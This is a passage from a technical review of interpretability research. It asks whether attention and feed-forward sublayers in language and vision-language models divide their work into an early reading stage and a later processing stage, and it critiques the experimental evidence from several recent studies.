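Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, used the same six question types to estimate where information about the answer sits at each depth. They averaged the vectors at all image positions into one vector and those at all question positions into another. They then divided what the two averages reveal about the answer into four parts:

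```
total information = shared + image only + question only + joint
```

The shared part can be obtained from either average alone, while the joint part requires both. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image-only part was largest in the first two layers and then shrank. The question-only part began to rise steeply around layer 19 of 32 and made up about 82 percent of the total in the top layer. The curves for LLaVA-1.6-7B were very similar.

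By the time of the late rise, the question's positions already contain information from the image, so "question only" doesn't mean that the information came from the words. The rise may therefore not be a second stage in which the model works with language alone, although it looks like one. Wu and colleagues interpret it as visual information that the model has translated into language.

One of their own experiments makes that interpretation doubtful. They blocked attention from the question to the image in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B, so the question's positions had access only to text. For questions such as "In which part of the image is the dog?", the question-only information at the top then rose by 9.5 percent. It should have fallen sharply, because the words don't reveal where the dog is.

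The estimates also can't be literal amounts of information, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and the estimates for yes-or-no questions add up to 13.6 bits. Wu and colleagues had to compress the long vectors heavily and treat the result as approximately normally distributed to get any estimate, and they describe the outcome as a proxy. The bend in the curves near layer 19 probably reflects some real change in how the vectors are arranged, since it appeared at a similar depth for all six question types, but it is weak evidence that reasoning in language begins there.

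### Longer answers need the image for longer

A one-word answer is a special case, because the model can collect everything it needs from the image before it starts writing. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) studied eight newer models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo 2 families that write out their reasoning. Attention to the image tokens was strongest in the intermediate layers and during the first few tens of written tokens. It then faded as the models attended more to their own text.

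Attention weights are a poor guide to what a model uses, so Sammani and Deligiannis also removed all the image tokens from the top 5, 10 or 15 layers. The question tokens kept any information they had taken from the image in lower layers, so a loss of accuracy suggests that the model was still reading the image tokens directly in the top layers. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the models on mathematics problems with diagrams (WeMath), visual logic puzzles (LogicVista) and a test of visual illusions and false descriptions (HallusionBench).

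| Model (layers) | Benchmark | Intact | Top 5 without image | Top 10 | Top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B (36) | WeMath | 72.3 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (36) | LogicVista | 50.9 | 47.5 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (36) | HallusionBench | 73.8 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B (64) | WeMath | 74.3 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B (64) | LogicVista | 51.6 | 51.1 | 49.1 | 25.7 |
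| Qwen3-VL 32B (64) | HallusionBench | 75.7 | 75.7 | 73.6 | 69.3 |

On WeMath, removing the image from the larger model's top 10 layers did not lower its score, but removing it from the top 15 lowered the score by 20 points. The model must therefore have been reading the image at around 77 to 84 percent of its depth. That is very late for a reading stage, but Csordás and colleagues also found unusually late reading in Qwen 3 32B, the text model it is built on. The smaller model still relied on the image at about 58 to 72 percent of its depth on the same problems, and in somewhat later layers on the logic puzzles.

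Removing hundreds of tokens also changes the attention weights on the remaining tokens, so part of the damage may be a side effect of that change. But removing them from the top five layers does almost no damage, which suggests that the side effect is small, at least in those layers.

These studies don't show how much of the difference from LLaVA comes from the models and how much from the task. The task probably matters, because a model working through a geometry problem may not need the length of a particular side until its 80th token. That need isn't yet established when the model processes the question, so the question's positions have no basis for collecting the length. The 80th token then has to retrieve it directly from the image during its own pass through the layers.

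Reading does come first in the written answer, but the division is between earlier and later tokens rather than lower and higher layers. When Sammani and Deligiannis removed the image from every layer once Qwen3-VL 8B had written 50 tokens, its accuracy on LogicVista fell from 50.9 to 34.4 percent. Removing the image after 100 tokens lowered accuracy to 42.9 percent, and removing it after 200 lowered it only to 49.1, though this last figure is inflated because some answers had already ended. On HallusionBench, removing the image after 50 tokens made no difference.

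### Which sublayer writes more at image and text positions?

Shanbhag and colleagues measured norm share separately at image and text positions in three models, using 100 to 200 pictures. They averaged shares rather than lengths, which limits the influence of massive activations.

| Model (layers) | Image positions | Text positions |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 3B (18) | Attention at 40–60% in most layers, feed-forward above 80% in the last | Attention at 40–60% in most layers |
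| Qwen2-VL 2B (28) | Attention ahead in most layers, with a steep feed-forward rise late | Attention at about 60–70% until feed-forward rises late |
| PaliGemma 2 10B (42) | Feed-forward ahead early, attention ahead afterwards | Attention ahead throughout, mostly above 90% |

Qwen2-VL comes closest to the two-stage account. In PaliGemma 3B, attention and the feed-forward network are evenly balanced in almost every layer, and the image positions of PaliGemma 2 show the reverse of the predicted order. None of the three matches the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models, where attention wrote the longer vector only in the first few layers.

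The most striking late rise is at the image positions of PaliGemma 3B. It can't affect the answer, because no later attention sublayer can carry information from those positions to the last one.

The figures for PaliGemma 2 may also be unreliable because its language model, Gemma 2, normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream, whereas the formula that Shanbhag and colleagues give assumes a model that normalises only the input. If they recorded the outputs before normalisation, they measured different vectors from those added to the stream. Their results for this model do look inconsistent, since the contributions of both sublayers shrink with depth while the total change to the stream grows steeply in the last layers.

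Shanbhag and colleagues also argue that the models process the text first and retrieve information from the image only near the last layer. To test this in PaliGemma 3B, they replaced the image tokens' vectors in layers 15 to 17, the last three, with those from layers 2 to 4. The predictions hardly changed (the mean KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, was 0.20). Doing the same with the text tokens' vectors changed the predictions completely (34.2).

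The comparison is uneven because the text tokens include the last position, so the text patch erased most of the computation behind the prediction. The image patch would be just as harmless if the question tokens had absorbed the image information much earlier and the top layers no longer used the image tokens, as in LLaVA. The image patch therefore can't distinguish early retrieval from late retrieval of an unchanged image representation.

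The other evidence is that the last position gives the average image token much less attention than the average text token, with a modest increase near the top of the model. But with 1,024 image tokens, an average weight of 0.0005 would already add up to half of all attention. The reported peak of 0.0013 would add up to 133 percent, which is impossible, so these figures can't be the average attention per image token, as they appear to be.

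### Attention rearranges, feed-forward sublayers add

*Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* compares the two sublayers by what they do to the geometry of the stream. It covers 15 variants from the Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT families. Let X be the matrix of all token vectors before a sublayer adds its output, and X′ the matrix afterwards. The researchers calculated a score called representation information discrepancy, or RID:

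```
RID = |erank(X′) − erank(X)| / min(S, H)
      + ( ‖(I − P)X′‖ + ‖X′(I − Q)‖ ) / (2‖X′‖)
```

S is the number of tokens, H is the number of entries in each vector, and erank is the entropy version of effective rank. P projects onto the patterns across tokens that X already contains, and Q projects onto the directions that X's vectors already use. The second line of the formula therefore measures how much of X′ lies outside what X already contained.

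A second score, mixing information gain (MixIG), uses the cosine similarity between every pair of tokens. For each token, the researchers turn its similarities to all tokens into positive weights that sum to one, then compute the entropy of these weights. MixIG is the change in the average entropy across tokens when the sublayer adds its output. A positive value means that the similarities have become more even on average, which the researchers take as a sign that information has mixed between tokens.

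| What enters the stream | RID | MixIG |
|---|---|---|
| Attention's output | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Feed-forward output | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Random vectors in place of attention's output | 0.61 | −0.80 |
| Output of attention with random weight matrices | 0.44 | −0.50 |

A RID of 0.06 is about what encoding word order causes by itself (0.062). By this measure, attention adds almost no new directions and mainly rearranges what the vectors already contain. The feed-forward sublayers add new directions but hardly mix the tokens. This contrast held in all 15 variants.

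Attention's low RID isn't simply due to short outputs, which can't add much in a new direction. The random vectors had roughly the same mean and spread as attention's real output but ten times its RID. The feed-forward sublayers had no such control, so some of their higher score may come from longer outputs.

The MixIG values are harder to interpret. They can't be plain averages per layer, because each layer starts at the entropy where the previous one ended. Gains of 0.63 in each of 28 layers would add up to 17.6, but the entropy over 1,000 tokens can't exceed 6.9. The signs and order of the values are therefore more reliable than their sizes.

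The scores in the table combine all layers, so they can't show whether the balance between the sublayers shifts with depth. Attention mixed the tokens most in the first layer and again about 40 percent of the way through the model, with little mixing in most other layers. This pattern doesn't show that the feed-forward sublayers take over later. The study is good evidence for the usual summary that attention routes information and feed-forward sublayers transform it, but only slight evidence that this happens in two stages.

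### What happens when attention looks at random?

The title refers to a different experiment. The researchers replaced the scores that determine which parts of an image the models attend to with preset values, taken from the image encoder's attention, a simple measure of how much detail each patch contains, or random noise. The models mostly did as well as before or slightly better. The table gives accuracy in percent with the original scores and with noise.

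| Model | Share of heads replaced | POPE | MMMU | VMCBench | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30% in 27 of 28 layers | 86.5 → 87.5 | 51.8 → 51.8 | 74.3 → 74.8 | 63.3 → 62.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 60% in 6 of 32 layers | 74.4 → 75.0 | 34.1 → 35.2 | 48.7 → 50.7 | 21.9 → 22.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 30% in 7 of 28 layers | 86.2 → 87.3 | 41.5 → 41.0 | 66.8 → 67.8 | 63.7 → 64.3 |

The replacement leaves most of the attention in place, so the result doesn't show that attention is useless. In Qwen2.5-VL, 70 percent of the heads work normally, as does the whole first layer, where attention mixes tokens strongly. In the two LLaVA models, about 90 percent of the heads work normally. The researchers chose which heads and layers to replace by testing different choices on VMCBench, so the small gains on that benchmark partly result from picking the best setting.

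A head with random scores still copies real value vectors, so it produces a rough average over the image. If the scores over 1,000 image tokens followed a standard normal distribution, the softmax would spread its weights about as widely as equal weights on 370 tokens. Such a head can't pick out the dog, but it can still pass on what sort of scene the dog is in. Many heads may normally contribute no more than this. The general information that LLaVA's question positions receive from the image in the lowest layers could survive such averaging quite well.

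When the researchers replaced all heads instead of a selection, the effect differed widely between models. Qwen2.5-VL 7B fell only from 74.3 to 71.0 percent on VMCBench. LLaVA-OneVision fell from 66.8 to 30.1 percent, although the change affected only its top seven layers. It therefore needed some of the attention in those layers, even though it could do without any one of several selections of heads. Orsta 7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL with further training in reasoning, scored 60.4 percent with a middle group of heads replaced and 8.7 percent with all heads replaced. The second score is worse than guessing on a multiple-choice test, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in the required form.

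The same study contains better evidence about depth than its main scores, because the researchers also moved the replacement up and down the stack. These are accuracies on VMCBench with noise in blocks of equal size:

| LLaVA-1.5 7B (intact 48.7) | Accuracy | LLaVA-OneVision 7B (intact 66.8) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 2–7 | 36.3 | Layers 0–6 | 52.1 |
| Layers 6–11 | 40.3 | Layers 7–13 | 65.4 |
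| Layers 12–17 | 46.9 | Layers 14–20 | 66.3 |
| Layers 18–23 | 50.7 | Layers 21–27 | 67.8 |

The attention pattern matters much more in the lower layers than in the upper ones. For LLaVA-1.5, this fits the blocking experiments by Zhang and colleagues, which place image reading in the first third of a larger model from the same family. The table probably exaggerates the contrast, because early damage has more layers in which to grow. It supports the reading claim for these two models, but it doesn't compare attention with the feed-forward sublayers.

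The researchers add that attention is often on the wrong part of the image. Of the strong attention links between image tokens, 13.1 percent involved the object in question when the model answered correctly, but only 4.2 percent did when it was wrong. Object size could explain much of this difference, because a larger object covers more patches, which gives it more links, and is also easier to recognise.

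### Do the two rank results conflict?

Eliasof found that in text models, attention raised the effective rank at the point of greatest compression and the feed-forward sublayer lowered it. This doesn't contradict the finding that feed-forward sublayers add new directions, because the two scores measure different things.

RID takes the absolute value of the change in effective rank, so a fall and a rise of the same size count equally. It then adds the share of the vectors that lies in new directions. A sublayer can write in a completely new direction and still lower the effective rank if it writes so strongly that the old directions contribute little to that rank.

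Suppose that a set of token vectors varies along two directions, each with a singular value of 3. A feed-forward sublayer then adds a third, perpendicular direction with a singular value of 10:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, entropy version (used in RID) | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Effective rank from squared singular values (used by Eliasof) | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Share of the vectors' length in new directions | – | 0.92 |

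The same update raises one effective rank and lowers the other, and the resulting vectors are almost entirely new. A high RID for feed-forward sublayers is therefore not evidence against compression.

The results for attention don't contradict each other either. Eliasof divided the change in rank by the starting rank, while RID divides it by the largest possible rank. Suppose attention raises the effective rank of 1,000 token vectors from 50 to 53. That would be a 6 percent rise by Eliasof's measure, but it would add only 0.003 to RID, too little to notice in a score of 0.06.

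The studies also took measurements at different depths and on different inputs. Eliasof's averages come from a single point in each text model, whereas the RID scores combine all layers and use prompts made up mostly of image tokens. Neighbouring image patches of sky or wall are often nearly alike, which could change the effective rank before any sublayer processes them.

Comparing Qwen2.5-7B, which Eliasof tested, with Qwen2.5-VL 7B would be much more direct, because their language models have the same design. Researchers could measure the signed change in effective rank after each sublayer, in every layer of both models, with and without an image in the prompt. If the feed-forward sublayers compressed the text tokens but expanded the image tokens, the two types would need separate explanations. If the sign changed with depth in both models, that would be much better evidence for two stages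 than either study provides.

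## Does the division survive changes of architecture and training?

Language modelling doesn't require the two-stage division. Researchers have trained working models with no feed-forward sublayers, and others with none in the top layers. In experiments where each position in the stack could hold either an attention or a feed-forward sublayer, attention mostly worked better near the bottom. But how much of the computation each type does also depends on the design of the other.

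### Shuffling the sublayers

Press, Smith and Levy (2019), in *Improving Transformer Models by Reordering their Sublayers*, took a standard model with 16 layers, shuffled its 32 sublayers into 20 random orders, and trained a model with each order from scratch on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. For 20 more models, they also chose the number of sublayers of each type at random, keeping the total parameter count the same. The table gives perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

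| Order of sublayers | Models trained | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard alternation | 5 | 18.25 to 19.13, average 18.65 |
| Random, 16 of each type | 20 | 18.19 to 20.74, average 19.23 |
| Random order and random numbers | 20 | 18.12 to 22.80, average 19.78 |
| 16 attention, then 16 feed-forward | 1 | 18.82 |
| "Sandwich" (explained below) | 5 | Average 17.98 |

Eleven of the 40 randomly ordered models beat the standard order's average, but only two beat its best run. Each random order was trained only once, and the standard model's perplexity varied by almost 0.9 between runs that differed only in their random seed, so some of the differences between orders are probably luck.

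To see what the 11 better models had in common, the researchers split every model into a bottom and a top half with equal numbers of parameters. The better models tended to have more attention in the bottom half and more feed-forward sublayers in the top half. For models with 16 sublayers of each type, these two patterns are the same finding, because any attention missing from one half must be in the other.

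The model with all its attention at the bottom is the two-stage account built literally. It did about as well as the standard model. The best order was a compromise that Press and colleagues call a sandwich, with A for attention, F for feed-forward and the input entering on the left:

```
AAAAAA AFAFAFAFAFAFAFAFAFAF FFFFFF
```

The drop in average perplexity from 18.65 to 17.98 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose by about 4 percent. On a collection of books, the sandwich ordering lowered perplexity from 11.89 to 10.83. The gain was tiny or absent when models predicted single characters, and reordering made no significant difference to English-to-German translation. So the benefit of putting attention first depends on the task, even among text tasks.

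### Using less attention

A year later, Mandava, Migacz and Fit-Florea (2020), in *Pay Attention when Required*, used a search procedure to choose what went in each of 32 positions in the stack. Each position started as a weighted mixture of an attention sublayer, a feed-forward sublayer and nothing. Training adjusted the mixture weights together with the rest of the model, and the researchers then kept the option with the largest weight at each position. Across six searches with different random seeds, the top third of the stack averaged fewer than one attention sublayer.

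They turned this into a fixed design with six attention sublayers, spread over the lower two thirds, and 26 feed-forward sublayers. It had the same perplexity on Wikipedia, 22.7, as the standard model with 16 of each, and took 9.9 milliseconds per prediction step instead of 15.2. The comparison slightly favors the new design because feed-forward sublayers usually have about twice as many parameters as attention sublayers, so the swap probably made the model larger.

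Mandava and colleagues also trained the sandwich order on their own base model, and most of its advantage disappeared (22.6 against 22.7). This suggests that the gain is fragile, though it doesn't refute the earlier result, because the base model was different. The evidence that a model can manage with little attention near the top is stronger than the evidence that this arrangement improves it.

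The same design rules worked less well on one task in BERT. With 5 attention sublayers instead of 12, the model matched the original at judging a sentence's sentiment, but its SQuAD score fell from 88.4 to 87.4. SQuAD is also the task on which Mistral and Yi still depended on earlier tokens near the top of the stack.

Speech recognition experiments gave a similar result, though they removed much less of the attention. *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers* (2020) reports tests of models with 12-layer encoders on recorded telephone conversations. Replacing attention with feed-forward sublayers in the top two encoder layers changed the word error rate from 9.0 to 8.9 percent. Replacing it in the top three raised the rate to 9.5 percent.

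### Taking feed-forward sublayers away from the ends

These experiments are old, and their models were small even then. In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) trained models of the Llama design from scratch, with 12, 24 and 40 layers. They kept attention in every layer but removed the feed-forward sublayers from some layers and widened the remaining ones to keep the total number of parameters the same. They placed the widened sublayers at the bottom, in the middle or at the top.

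Placing the feed-forward sublayers in the middle 70 percent of layers was the most reliable choice, and it beat the standard design on several benchmarks. If feed-forward sublayers contributed mostly in late layers, placing them at the top should have been best. Top placement was usually better than bottom placement, at least in the 12- and 24-layer models when 70 to 90 percent of the layers kept a feed-forward sublayer. In a 40-layer model, middle placement leaves only attention in the bottom six and top six layers. Having only attention in the top layers is nearly the opposite of what Mandava and colleagues' search produced.

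Both results can be right. The model may need some nonlinear processing after most of the reading, and it may matter little which sublayer makes the last adjustments. Concentrating the feed-forward capacity in only 10 to 30 percent of layers made almost all the models worse than the standard design, wherever those layers were placed, probably because the models' vectors passed through too few nonlinear steps.

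### Why a better order doesn't show how standard models compute

The sandwich model's good perplexity shows that a transformer can learn to work without late attention, but not that ordinary transformers already do their reading first and get no benefit from late attention. A model that never has late attention can learn another way to do the same job during training. GPT-2 XL was trained with attention in all 48 layers, and most of the heads that learned to extract facts are in its upper half. A model without attention there would have to extract those facts in lower layers or at an earlier position in the text.

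Press and colleagues found some direct evidence that reordering the layers changes the computation. They matched up the heads of two models and measured the average distance between their attention weights. It was about 1.08 thousandths between two standard models with different random seeds and 1.07 between two sandwich models, but 1.29 between a standard model and a sandwich model. So the heads in a sandwich model learn to attend differently, rather than doing the same work in a new order.

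They also write that they have no explanation for the improvement. The order may make training easier without matching any natural sequence of steps. The sandwich model's perplexity varied less between seeds than the standard model's (a standard deviation of 0.10 against 0.34), which would fit this explanation, but five runs of each are too few to be strong evidence.

The feed-forward experiments also show that a trained model can depend heavily on a sublayer that a new model could be trained without. Busigin and Pinter found that Llama 2 needs the feed-forward sublayer in its first layer to put split words back together. Yet the models that Ikeda and colleagues trained without feed-forward sublayers in the lowest layers did better than standard ones.

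Perplexity also averages over every token, and many tokens are easy to predict from their neighbours. Suppose that late attention matters for only 1 token in 100, and that losing it halves the probability of the right answer. The average loss then rises by 0.007, which would raise a perplexity of 18.65 to 18.78. That increase is well within the spread between seeds, but the damage would be obvious on a test made up of such tokens.

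### Sending the first attention output to every layer

Kim, Na and colleagues (2025), in *First Attentions Last*, tested an alternative to parallel layers, in which each feed-forward sublayer gets the attention output of the first layer instead of its own layer's. With a₁ for the first layer's attention output, the three versions of the feed-forward sublayer are:

```
standard:   m = FeedForward(Norm(h + a))
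parallel:   m = FeedForward(Norm(h))
rerouted:   m = FeedForward(Norm(h) + Norm(a₁))
```

The first layer was chosen because trained GPT-2 models seemed to depend on it most. Removing its attention raised perplexity far more than removing attention from any other layer. New models of two sizes were then trained from scratch. A fourth version keeps the current layer's attention output and adds the first layer's attention output to it.

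| Version | Perplexity, 774 million parameters | Perplexity, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.75 | 14.72 |
| Parallel | 17.80 | not reported |
| Rerouted | 17.55 | 14.23 |
| Standard plus first attention output | 17.24 | 14.12 |

The rerouted model performed slightly better than the standard one. It also took about a third less time to train on four graphics processors, because the attention and feed-forward sublayers could run in parallel. Every layer still runs its own attention, and the next layer's feed-forward sublayer can use the result, so these findings don't clearly support the idea that a model reads once, at the bottom, and then processes what it has read.

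The experiment does show that the order inside a layer matters little. The parallel version's perplexity was only 0.05 points worse. This agrees with the earlier finding that Pythia, which has parallel layers, goes through most of the same stages as GPT-2.

The special role of the first attention sublayer is harder to interpret. Removing it may do the most harm simply because early errors have more layers in which to grow. The gain from adding its output everywhere is better evidence that the output contains something useful. Kim and colleagues suggest that this early signal gets diluted as the residual stream grows, and that later layers benefit from a fresh copy. If so, feed-forward sublayers in a standard model would work better with a cleaner version of early attention's output than they receive, which is at least loosely consistent with the two-stage account.

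### When the feed-forward sublayer is a mixture of experts

Many recent language models replace the single feed-forward network in a layer with several smaller ones, called experts, and a small network called the router sends each token to one or a few of them. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Gabriel Smithline and Chris Mascioli tested whether this changes what attention learns. They trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic, with either an ordinary feed-forward sublayer or four experts that together had the same number of parameters. The router chose one expert per token, so each token had access to 64 feed-forward neurons, compared with 256 in the ordinary model.

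One task was to add 7 to a three-digit number and write the answer starting with the last digit. For 593 + 7, the model writes 0, 0, 6 and a final 0 for the thousands. Most digits stay the same, but attention has to detect whether there is a carry. The other task was modular addition, in which the model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 113.

On modular addition, the feed-forward sublayer supplied 88 to 99 percent of the correct answer's score in every design, measured by direct logit attribution. On the task of adding 7, attention supplied about 40 percent with an ordinary feed-forward sublayer and about 60 percent with experts. The balance thus depended on both the task and the architecture, although all these models had a single layer and reached very high accuracy.

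To find out which feature of the mixture was responsible, the researchers trained two more variants. One had a narrow ordinary feed-forward sublayer with 64 neurons. The other had four experts and a router that kept its random starting weights. The table gives the percentage of digits the models got right when adding 7 with one sublayer's output set to zero, averaged over five runs.

| Feed-forward design | Neurons per token | Without feed-forward | Without attention |
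|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 256 | 11.9 | 32.3 |
| Narrow | 64 | 23.7 | 19.8 |
| Experts, trained router | 64 | 44.3 | 16.8 |
| Experts, random router | 64 | 49.1 | 15.8 |

Reducing the neurons available to each token moved some of the work to attention, and dividing those neurons among experts moved more. This shift did not require learned routing. Most of the effect disappeared when the router sent each token to two experts, with accuracy without the feed-forward output falling from 44.3 to 18.7 percent.

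The figures in the last column are inflated because the thousands digit is 0 for 993 of the 1,000 possible inputs. A model that always answers 0 for that digit and gets the others wrong still scores almost 25 percent.

Modular addition also shows that a sublayer's share of the score can be a poor measure of its importance. Attention supplied at most 12 percent of the score, but removing it cut accuracy to 0.88 percent, the same as guessing among 113 answers. Without attention, the feed-forward sublayer at the last position doesn't receive the two numbers it has to add. In the other task, the feed-forward sublayer supplied about 60 percent of the score for the tens digit. Yet replacing its output with the output from another sum changed the answer in only about 10 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent for attention. Attention carried the information that decided between possible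 answers, while the feed-forward output mostly added to the score.

Either sublayer could learn to add 7 while the other kept its random starting weights, so what each does in a normal model depends partly on their being trained together. Smithline and Mascioli don't claim that the effect carries over to large models, and it may not, because large models usually send each token to several experts, which removed most of the effect here. The experiment also used only one layer, so it can't test whether attention's work comes earlier in the stack. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that a mixture-of-experts model divides its work like the older Llama and GPT-2 models that supply most of the evidence.

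### Do looped models start again?

A looped model runs the same block of layers several times before it predicts a token. Ouro 1.4B, for example, runs its 24 layers four times, for 96 layers of computation. From the second loop on, attention receives vectors that have already been through every feed-forward sublayer in the block. If attention still matters in those loops, the two-stage account can't describe the whole pass and could at best describe each loop separately.

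In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Hugh Blayney, Álvaro Arroyo and colleagues looked for such repeating stages in four models. Their main measure was how evenly each position spreads its attention over the tokens it can see:

```
mixing score = average over positions i ≥ 2 of  entropy(weights at i) / log i
```

The score is 0 if every position attends to only one token and 1 if every position attends equally to all available tokens. For each loop, the researchers plotted this score across the layers and correlated the curve with that of an ordinary model. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two curves have the same shape.

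| Model | Layers before, inside and after the loop | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, converted to a looped model | 4, 6, 4 | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 0.47 |
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | −0.24 |

The two highest correlations include the layers outside the loop, which run only once. In the converted Llama, those are eight of the 14 layers compared, and they come from the same ordinary model used as the standard. Ouro has no such layers, so its moderate correlation is a stricter test. Small models that the team trained from scratch, with the number of loops fixed at four, also developed mixing stages that repeated in every loop.

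That a layer behaves alike from one loop to the next is not very surprising, since its weights are the same. In Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama, the vectors also soon settle into a cycle, so that each layer receives almost the same input every time. Blayney and colleagues prove that its attention weights must then settle too:

```
change in attention weights  ≤  (B κ / √d) · change in the layer's input
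```

Here B is an upper limit on the size of the input, κ is the size of the product of the query and key matrices, and d is the length of a key. The pattern within one loop resembles that of a whole ordinary model, at least in three of the four cases.

Huginn is the exception, probably because it normalises the residual stream itself after every sublayer, which prevents massive activations. To test this explanation, the researchers zeroed the feed-forward output that produces massive activations in the second layer of the converted Llama. Its mixing stages then no longer resembled those of the ordinary model. A feed-forward sublayer near the bottom of the model thus shapes what attention does in the layers above, which fits poorly with the view that attention comes first.

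Other measurements suggest that Ouro partly starts again in each loop. Its intermediate answers, read with the logit lens, become more accurate towards the end of a loop, get worse in the early layers of the next, and then recover. The vectors apparently move away from the form needed to predict a word, then return to it.

This is good evidence for recurring stages, but not for a recurring handover from attention to feed-forward sublayers. The team measured attention patterns and the vectors between layers, but didn't compare the outputs of the two sublayers. Testing whether attention late in a loop is as dispensable as late attention often is in ordinary models would require ablating each sublayer at every depth of every loop.

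### Models that mix attention with recurrences

Some language models keep attention in only a few layers and use linear recurrences in the others. In its simplest form, a linear recurrence carries a matrix S from each token to the next:

```
Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ
outputₜ = Sₜqₜ
```

The query q, key k and value v play much the same roles as in attention. But S has a fixed size however long the text is, so it can't keep every earlier token exactly.

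These hybrid models make it harder to tell which layers do the reading. If a model has attention in every fourth layer, the recurrences in the other layers still move information between tokens, so its good performance wouldn't show that three quarters of its layers do no reading. It would be more useful to compare the effects of ablating recurrences and ablating attention at the same depth. Because a recurrence keeps only a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens, it preserves exact words poorly, and the few attention sublayers might specialise in retrieving names, numbers and phrases. If the attention sublayers near the top were indispensable for this, reading would end late in hybrids too, even though most of their layers contain no attention.

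### Size and training

The division isn't clearly sharper in larger models. Kim and colleagues' rerouted design improved perplexity by 0.20 points in the smaller model and 0.49 in the larger one, but the larger model also had more layers (48 instead of 36), so depth may explain the difference. In the study of feed-forward placement, most designs with feed-forward sublayers in 70 to 90 percent of the layers beat the standard design on all tasks in the smallest model and the 40-layer model. The benefit was less consistent in the 24-layer model, which has as many parameters as the 40-layer one.

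Among pretrained models, Llama 3 70B degrades much less than Llama 3 8B when half the attention sublayers are removed, but this may be only because its 80 layers include more redundant ones than the smaller model's 32. The curves of sublayer output look similar across Llama 3.1 sizes but not across Qwen 3 sizes, so model family seems to matter at least as much as size.

It is also unclear when in training the balance between the sublayers develops. Chen, Bruna and Bietti's small models learned word pairs first and context afterwards, and the dip in Pythia-410M's effective rank grew during training, but neither result shows how the balance changes at each depth.

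Pythia would be convenient for this because its developers published checkpoints from throughout training. One could measure norm share and ablation damage in every layer at each checkpoint. If attention's contribution to the upper layers fell early, while the model was still learning which words commonly follow each other, the division would look like a by-product of how quickly the two sublayers learn. If it fell later, when the model starts to use distant context, that would suggest the model had learned an efficient way to organise how it processes the input.
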